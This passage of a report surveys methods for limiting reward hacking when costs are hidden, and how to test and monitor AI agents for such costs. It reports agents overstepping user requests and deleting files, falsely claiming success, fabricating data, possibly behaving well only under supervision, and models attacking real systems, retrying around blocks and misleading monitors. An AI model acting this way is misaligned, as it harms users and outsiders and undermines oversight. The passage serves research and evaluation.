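The main theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true value relative to the base policy:

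(gain in U)/σ_U ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in R)/σ_R − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

Here σ_U and σ_R are the standard deviations of U and R under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is the average, over the situations that the new policy visits, of

(how often the new policy visits it)/(how often the base policy does) − 1.

Suppose the base policy shows feed A 90% of the time, feed B 9.9% and feed C 0.1%. The correlation r is then about 0.79. Always showing feed B gives a χ² of 9.1, and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.44 points of true value, compared with an actual gain of 0.91. Always showing feed C gives a χ² of 999, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 4.8 points, compared with an actual loss of 4.1. A company that maximised the guarantee would therefore prefer feed B.

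The result depends heavily on the correlation r. If the base policy shows feed C 1% of the time and feed B 9%, as the editors did, r drops to about −0.08 and the theorem no longer applies. The company also cannot calculate r from the rewards alone, so it has to measure the cost for a sample of what the base policy does, or assume a value.

The penalty applies to the situations a policy reaches, not just to the actions it takes in each one, because small differences in action can build up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked almost identical to the base policy, but it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. If a feed delayed sleep by a few seconds with each video, the delays would add up in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement.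 For a chatbot that gives a single answer to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

Developers usually train chatbots with a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. Suppose a new policy spends 1% of its time in a situation that the base policy reaches once in a million steps, which is 10,000 times as often. This adds about 0.01 × ln(10,000) = 0.09 to the KL divergence but 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to χ². The χ² figure reflects the danger better, because a situation that rare could be about 1,000 standard deviations worse than average without the base policy's records showing much variation. Spending 1% of the time there would lose 10 standard deviations, which is the square root of the χ² figure.

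Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The figures are true rewards, so higher is better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato-watering grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Trained on R, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
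| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In every environment, training without a penalty was disastrous and training with the χ² penalty beat the base policy. The pandemic environment is the closest to having an unobserved side effect, because its reward left out the political cost of lockdown decisions. There, the χ² penalty achieved only about 11% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, compared with 84% for traffic and 86% for glucose. Staying close to the base policy prevented most of the harm but did not make up for the information missing from the reward.

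The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a company with a hidden cost could not do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) avoids this by choosing the policy with the best worst case over every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In the feed example, its tighter formula raises the guaranteed gain for feed B from 0.44 to 0.60. Its policies had better worst-case results than those from the earlier method, which estimated the divergence badly, so its policies sometimes entered situations that the base policy never visits.

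They still had to choose r, and they say there is no principled way to do so. A second version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which makes it less cautious. It lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a feature missing from its list. A harm that nobody has thought of would also be missing from the list.

### Stopping early

A team can also limit optimisation by stopping training before the true reward starts to fall. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect rewards in thousands of small simulated worlds. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell during training.

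They explain this with geometry. If we describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises R fastest. Inside the solid, this is the direction of R, which also raises U if the angle between the two is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower U. After each turn, R also rises more slowly per unit of distance.

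This slowdown provides a stopping rule. If the team believes that the angle between R and U is at most θ, it should stop as soon as

(gain in R)/(distance moved) < sin(θ) × (length of R).

For an angle of 30°, that means stopping when R rises at less than half its full rate. The policy is then moving at more than 60° to R, so if the true objective is on the other side of R, the policy could be moving at more than 90° to it. Similarly, moving from feed A to feed B gains 2 points for one unit of distance, while moving from B to C gains 3 points for another five units, or 0.6 per unit. If each unit might do 1.5 points of harm, the company should stop at feed B.

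In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any objective within the angle θ might get worse. If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection.

One objection in the comments on the researchers' blog post, also called *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, is that serious failures occur where the proxy is no longer even roughly right. When the British offered a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the reward then had nothing to do with reducing their number. One of the researchers replied that their angle counts all states and actions equally, so a reward that looks accurate for ordinary snake hunting could still be at a large angle to the true objective. This answers the objection within the theory,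 but the team then has to know how R and U compare in situations that nobody has seen yet.

The other objection is that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. An agent rewarded for moving right in a Mario game also becomes more likely to fall into the first pit, so an objective that rewards falling would at first improve along with the proxy. Protecting that objective too would mean stopping training before the agent learned to jump the pit. The reply was that a limit on the angle rules out objectives so opposed to the proxy. The smaller the angle the team can justify, the longer the rule lets the agent train.

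### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

A mentor can respond to new situations, unlike a base policy, which is a fixed record of behaviour. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case across those models. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to a model in which an action is harmless, 37% to one in which it is slightly harmful, and 3% to one in which it is catastrophic. The first two models total 97%, so the agent ignores the catastrophic model if β = 0.95 but includes it if β = 0.98.

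A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so it relies on a mentor to show it better strategies. It asks for help when, under a plausible model of the mentor and the world, the mentor could earn noticeably more reward than the agent's own cautious plan guarantees. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of it asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for a given type of event that has never happened, a high enough β makes the agent very unlikely to be the first to cause it, even if the designer hasn't specified the event.

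Its successor reaches a similar result more simply. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, have an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. If p is the chance that the reward drops to −L for good, the predicted value is at most

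1 − (L + 1)p,

so the mentor always takes over when p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, that is one chance in 500.

The agent becomes wary of new events because its past experience cannot rule out a world in which they lead to disaster. For example, if no feed has ever kept half a city awake until dawn, the data are consistent with a world where rewards collapse as soon as one does. The simpler the event is to describe, the more probability the agent gives to such a world. If the shortest program that recognises an event is K bits long, the agent will never cause that event before a mentor does, provided that

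L ≥ 2^(K + c),

where c is a fixed but unknown constant. An event that takes ten more bits to describe needs an L about 1,000 times as large, and a larger L can lead the agent to hand over to mentors more often.

Mentors also take over at random moments so that the agent can learn from them. The agent then matches its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, which is about 10,000 in a million, ignoring constants. But the constants matter, because under the proof's schedule with a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor would still choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth. As with asking for help before an irreversible action, the proof shows that the agent eventually stops needing mentors, but not that it needs them rarely enough to be practical.

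Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly, and they have not yet tested an approximation. The agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors cannot. It might also build a successor that lacks this restraint, and a mentor might then be unable to stop the successor.

Both agents have a more basic limitation when costs are hidden, because they maximise the observed reward and their safety guarantees cover only events that have not happened before. If the mentor is the company's present ranking system, teenagers have already lost sleep under it, so neither proof rules out the agent causing more sleep loss.

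### When caution backfires

Pessimism can also lead to worse results than ordinary training. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that always planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. A worst case can be so bad that every useful action looks unacceptable.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a different danger in *Pessimism's Paradox*, that caution in one stage of training makes a later stage riskier. They first trained a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, with a low, medium or high penalty for departing from the original model. A higher penalty made the model more cautious. They then trained each version on a learned reward while it solved school mathematics problems, and tracked how far that reward rose above the model's real accuracy. Their measure of total damage was 31.1 for the low penalty, 43.0 for the medium and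 145.8 for the high. They suggest that a cautious model gives less varied answers, which makes errors in the learned reward easier to exploit.

The evidence for this is weak. Three results would come out in that order by chance one time in six. For most of the training, the learned reward had risen less than accuracy, and the damage measure ignores those periods. The least cautious model had by far the largest swings, down to −3 million, probably because the measure divides by a starting value that can be close to zero. The models' word choices were about equally varied before the second stage, and the paper's proof that caution reduces this variety actually shows the opposite. The experiment still raises a reasonable concern, because a penalty in the first stage doesn't guarantee anything about what a different reward will do in the second. A team that trains in stages should therefore measure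 how far the model departs from the same trusted policy throughout.

A more common complaint is that caution sacrifices too much capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation adds too little safety for the performance it loses, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is accurate. The paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent is trained to plan, which can prevent elaborate schemes without reducing performance on short tasks. For a feed, that might remove the incentive to build a user's habit over months, but not the incentive to keep them watching tonight.

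The most serious objection to pessimism is that it keeps a harmful status quo in place. Suppose feed A does 6 points of harm to teenagers through lost sleep, and a gentler version that stops autoplay at midnight would earn 9 points and do 1 point of harm. The gentler feed is worth 8 and feed A only 4. But a company that assumes its present feed is harmless will keep it, because the new one earns less and, as far as the company knows, might do some harm. Quantilizing would not help either, because the gentler feed has the lowest reward and is therefore the first option a quantilizer discards.

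Treating feed A's harm as unknown is more honest, but it doesn't change the decision. Switching to the gentler feed certainly loses 1 point of reward and, in the worst case, saves no sleep. To justify the switch on worst-case grounds, the company needs evidence that it would reduce the harm by more than 1 point. A sleep study showing a reduction of at least 2 points would be enough, even if nobody learned the total harm from either feed.

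## Testing a system against costs it cannot see

A team that has chosen a penalty, a mentor or a limit on optimisation still has to find out whether that choice reduces harm. The system's own records can't show this because they don't include the harm. The evaluator needs test cases in which the harm is known but hidden from the system.

### A test with two scores

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup with the only copy of the login details for a live database. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents they tested deleted the backup. A test that checked only for leftover rubbish would have missed the damage.

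A test that catches it takes four steps:

1. Build cases where the evaluator knows the cost. Someone picks a harm and writes a program that detects it after the run, as SafeLife's side-effect score does. The system sees neither the program nor its result. It must be possible to finish the task without the harm, or the test only shows whether the system gives up. Qu and colleagues also script three imaginary agents, from cautious to reckless, and keep a case only if the reckless one does harm that the cautious one avoids.
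2. Report the reward and the hidden cost separately. Suppose one agent finishes 95 tasks out of 100 and does harm in 50, while another finishes 60 and does harm in 5. If a harm counts as much as a finished task, the second agent leads by 55 to 45. If it counts half as much, the first leads by 70 to 57.5. A single combined score would hide the choice of weight.
3. Keep the cost measure out of training and selection. Otherwise the results will look better than the method can achieve when the cost is really hidden, as with the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned on the true reward.
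4. Include harms that the method was not designed for. If the team built an impact penalty with deleted files in mind, the test should also cover loosened permissions and emails to the wrong person. It should include some changes that users want, too, to show how much useful work the penalty prevents.

### Language models in the gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds already separate the reward an agent sees from a performance score it doesn't see. Çağatan and Zhao turned all nine grids into text and ran four language models on them for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each grid. The prompt gave the model the grid, the symbol for its own position and four possible moves, but no goal, reward or safety rule.

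In the Absent Supervisor grid, the short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The visible reward deducts 30 points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The hidden performance function deducts the 30 points either way. In the table's other grid, which Çağatan and Zhao call Sokoban, a box blocks the short path.

| Model | Absent Supervisor: observed | Hidden | Sokoban: observed | Hidden |
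|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 37.42 | 28.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 41.18 | 34.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 42.40 | 34.10 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 32.32 | 22.82 |

The gap between GPT-5-mini's scores is 14.7 points in the first grid and only 6.4 in the second, mostly because the penalties differ in size. An agent that always crosses the forbidden tile has an average gap of about 15 points, because half its crossings go unpunished. All four models had gaps close to that, and they crossed the tile even when the supervisor was present, so they were not taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

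Leike and colleagues deduct at most 10 points in Sokoban, so a gap of 6.4 means that GPT-5-mini left the box stuck in at least 64% of episodes. An evaluator who compares different harms should report how often each one happens as well as the points lost.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored between −47 and −63 on both the observed and the hidden reward in Absent Supervisor, with little or no gap between the two. After training, two of three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the observed reward and 10 on the hidden one. The 14-billion-parameter model had reached about 40 and 25 when the researchers ran out of computing budget. Training opened a gap of about 15 points, but it also raised the hidden score by more than 60. Comparing models by the gap alone would therefore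 make a model that could hardly reach the goal look safer than one that usually did.

The larger model's averages suggest that it may have learned to behave well only under supervision, which would be worse than a gap alone. An agent that always crosses the tile would score about 28 and 13. The larger model's scores of 40 and 25 are roughly what we would expect from an agent that goes round the tile when the supervisor is present and crosses it otherwise. Separate averages for supervised and unsupervised episodes would show whether the model does this.

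Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, and none worked. They gave credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompted the model to explore, showed it ten past steps instead of two, and rewarded it for varied output. Strengthening the reward for varied output made the model incoherent. The researchers conclude that the models settle on the first rewarding strategy they find and never discover the safe one.

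Limited exploration can only be part of the explanation. Crossing the tile unsupervised earns more observed reward than going round it, so a model that had explored everything would still cross. In the boat race, the trained models stepped on and off one tile, earning about 22 points of observed reward and a hidden score near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no training on the grid, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. The two strategies earn nearly the same observed reward, and none of the remedies added any information about the hidden score.

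A good hidden score can also be an accident. In the off-switch grid, a tile on the agent's path may shut it down, and a safe agent doesn't disable the switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden score on this test, 41.27, but its written reasoning shows that it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect, walked into it, and concluded that it had collected it. The model might well disable a switch that it recognised. Evaluators should read a sample of the successful runs as well as the failures.

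One objection to the untrained models' results is that the prompts withheld the goal. A model that has never seen the reward can hardly be exploiting it, and heading for the goal by the shortest route is a sensible guess. Çağatan and Zhao tested this objection by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that the Thinking model scored without being told. Missing instructions therefore explain much of the Instruct model's failure, but perhaps not all of it. The test covered only one model on one grid, and the result may not carry over to Sokoban, where an instruction to reach the goal would still not mention the box. The objection is weaker against the training results, because those models did learn from the reward.

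### Agents that finish the task and do damage

Newer tests use realistic work. In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) study what they call harmful success, in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but does damage along the way. In one task, the user asks for a script that appends one file to another without adding the same content again on a second run. An agent met this requirement by emptying a file the user had never asked it to change.

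The benchmark began with 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks. A language model made each request slightly vaguer or gave the agent more discretion, and wrote a program to detect one specific harm. The original test of whether the agent had done the job stayed the same. If a weaker agent finished the task and did the harm, the case became a candidate. Other models rated the 1,046 candidates, and the best 150 went into the benchmark. Four stronger agents that had not been used to build it then attempted each task once.

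| Agent | Finished the task | Finished with the harm | Finished without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

The 58% figure is too high for ordinary tasks, because the benchmark contains only requests that had already led some agent into harm. Human reviewers also rejected 4 of 25 sampled tasks, for reasons such as the supposed harm arguably being what the user had asked for. Even if 16% of all the tasks were faulty and every faulty one had been counted as harm, valid cases of harm would still make up about 42% of the tasks. In other ways the figures are too low. The program checks for one harm per task and looks only at the final state, so it misses any other damage and any damage the agent later undid.

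An agent can also harm the customer it is serving. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs of τ-bench, where agents serve airline and retail customers under written company rules. The benchmark mainly checks whether the agent completed the task. Cao and colleagues also checked whether it had obeyed the rules, described them correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, and respected the customer's wishes and questions.

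| Model | Retail: reported success | With no violation | Airline: reported success | With no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved a violation. Mistral's model beat Kimi's in retail until the researchers excluded these cases. Mistral's model made up flight details and miscalculated refunds, while GPT-5 sometimes promised an action and never carried it out. GPT-5 also judged the runs and might have favoured its own, but the researchers read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94% or more of the flags for each model. The percentages don't measure harm, since a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden refund.

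Both benchmarks test the agent in environments with fairly few complications. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added everyday complications to 618 tasks in simulated phone apps. An acquaintance might ask the agent to change the user's instructions, or a payment might fail without the app showing whether the money had left the account. The "hidden cost" is mainly a drop in task success, from 69.5% to 31.3% on average across 16 models. But they also counted irreversible effects outside the task, which rose from 1.5% of runs to 20.0%. False or exaggerated claims of success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%.

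Much of the extra damage came from text that asked for a change in an app the task didn't involve. That is a narrower problem than side effects in general, and Lia and Dipta designed the complications themselves. Still, an evaluator who used only the tidy versions would have estimated the rate of irreversible damage at 1.5%.

None of these three studies tested a way to reduce the harm. The closest evidence comes from Qu and colleagues, who ran about 7,500 trials of four coding products. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped the user's request in 0.2% to 4.5% of trials, depending on the model. The three more permissive products did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. When products ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, their rates ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%.

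This suggests that the rules for when an agent has to ask matter at least as much as the model it runs on. But the products differ in other ways, and an agent that keeps stopping may finish less work. A better experiment would switch the questions on and off within one product and report how many questions the agent asks and how many tasks it finishes, along with the harm.

### A real case that the tests missed

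In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were trying to retrieve a secret piece of text from a machine in a fictional scenario. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed.

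Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. The models kept going when their actions could do harm, and they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. The exercise rewarded finding the text, and its score did not count damage to outsiders.

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned of behaviour this serious. They had never included an exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted limits. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but isolation isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

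The assessment also shows how a hidden cost can influence the choice between two systems. Anthropic had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. It trained one on tasks that rewarded accepting a legitimate obstacle. It trained the other without those tasks and penalised it for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

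Anthropic later built a simulated copy of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the test can't show how often the newer models would do the same to a real system.

### How a test can mislead

A test can understate how often a system oversteps if it spells out what the user has authorised. Qu and colleagues ran the same scenarios with and without such a passage. Claude Code never overstepped when the passage was included, but it did so at a rate of 17.1% when the passage was left out. Users rarely write out such limits, so the second figure is closer to what they would experience.

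A cost measure also becomes less reliable when a team uses it repeatedly to choose between systems. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all do harm in 5% of cases, and the team tests each on 100 cases. There is about a 53% chance that at least one version will do harm in no more than one of its 100 cases. If the team releases that version and reports a harm rate of 1%, the low figure is due to luck, and the true rate is still 5%. If the team also trains on the test cases, the agent may learn to avoid only the harms that the program detects. A final set of cases that nobody has used for training or selection gives a fair estimate the first time it is used, but not after that.

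Rare harms need very large samples. If each trial does harm with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without harm | Harm rate still possible | Harmful runs per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
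| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

Three of Anthropic's four incidents turned up in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. Those three involved six runs, or roughly one in 23,500. At this rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such run. This estimate assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A tester who runs one task 1,000 times learns little about other tasks, and four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise.

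Testers can find rare harms sooner by testing the situations where they are likely. *SNARE* (2026) uses an algorithm that gives more trials to the scenarios that have most often led a particular agent to overstep. Of 10,000 runs on harmless requests, 19.51% went beyond what the user had authorised, and the rate for the worst combination of agent and model was 11.9 times that for the best. Because this kind of search inflates the overall failure rate, a team needs a separate random sample of ordinary tasks to estimate how often users will encounter failures.

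Some harms take weeks to appear or appear only at large scale, so a clean test result before release is almost no evidence that a system won't cause them. An afternoon's trial of a feed can't show whether viewers will sleep badly next month, and the sleep-reminder campaign raised late-night use for weeks after it ended. Social effects are even harder to detect, because video makers change what they produce only after a new ranking reaches a large audience.

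### What to monitor after release

The two scores should stay separate after release. For a coding agent, the team can record which files, permissions and accounts changed during a session and compare them with what the user asked for. It should also check the agent's report against the log of its actions, since users are unlikely to look for damage after being told everything worked. For a feed, the team should measure sleep or well-being for months, both in users of the new ranking and in the random group that keeps the old one. It should look separately at teenagers and heavy users. Neither record covers people who do not use the system, so somebody has to collect complaints and reports from them.

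An automatic monitor can read far more sessions than people can, but the system's explanations may mislead it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning kept describing its environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the model had not written that it had caused harm. A team should therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

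Blocked actions are also worth counting, because a run of similar attempts after a refusal is a warning sign even if none succeeds. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different route to the same goal. Anthropic's tool for stopping dangerous actions would have denied 66% of the model's actions in the most serious incident, but only 7% in another.

The team also has to estimate what its monitor misses. To do this, the team can insert sessions with known harm and count how many the monitor flags. If the monitor catches half of them and finds 40 real cases in a week, the true number is probably nearer 80, or higher if the real cases are harder to spot. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the sessions the monitor passed. If they find no harm in 300 of these, the harm rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/n rule, which is 10,000 harmful sessions in every million.

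Before release, the team should write down which results would make it restrict or withdraw the system, and who has the authority to do so. Otherwise the team can easily overrule a vague warning, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.
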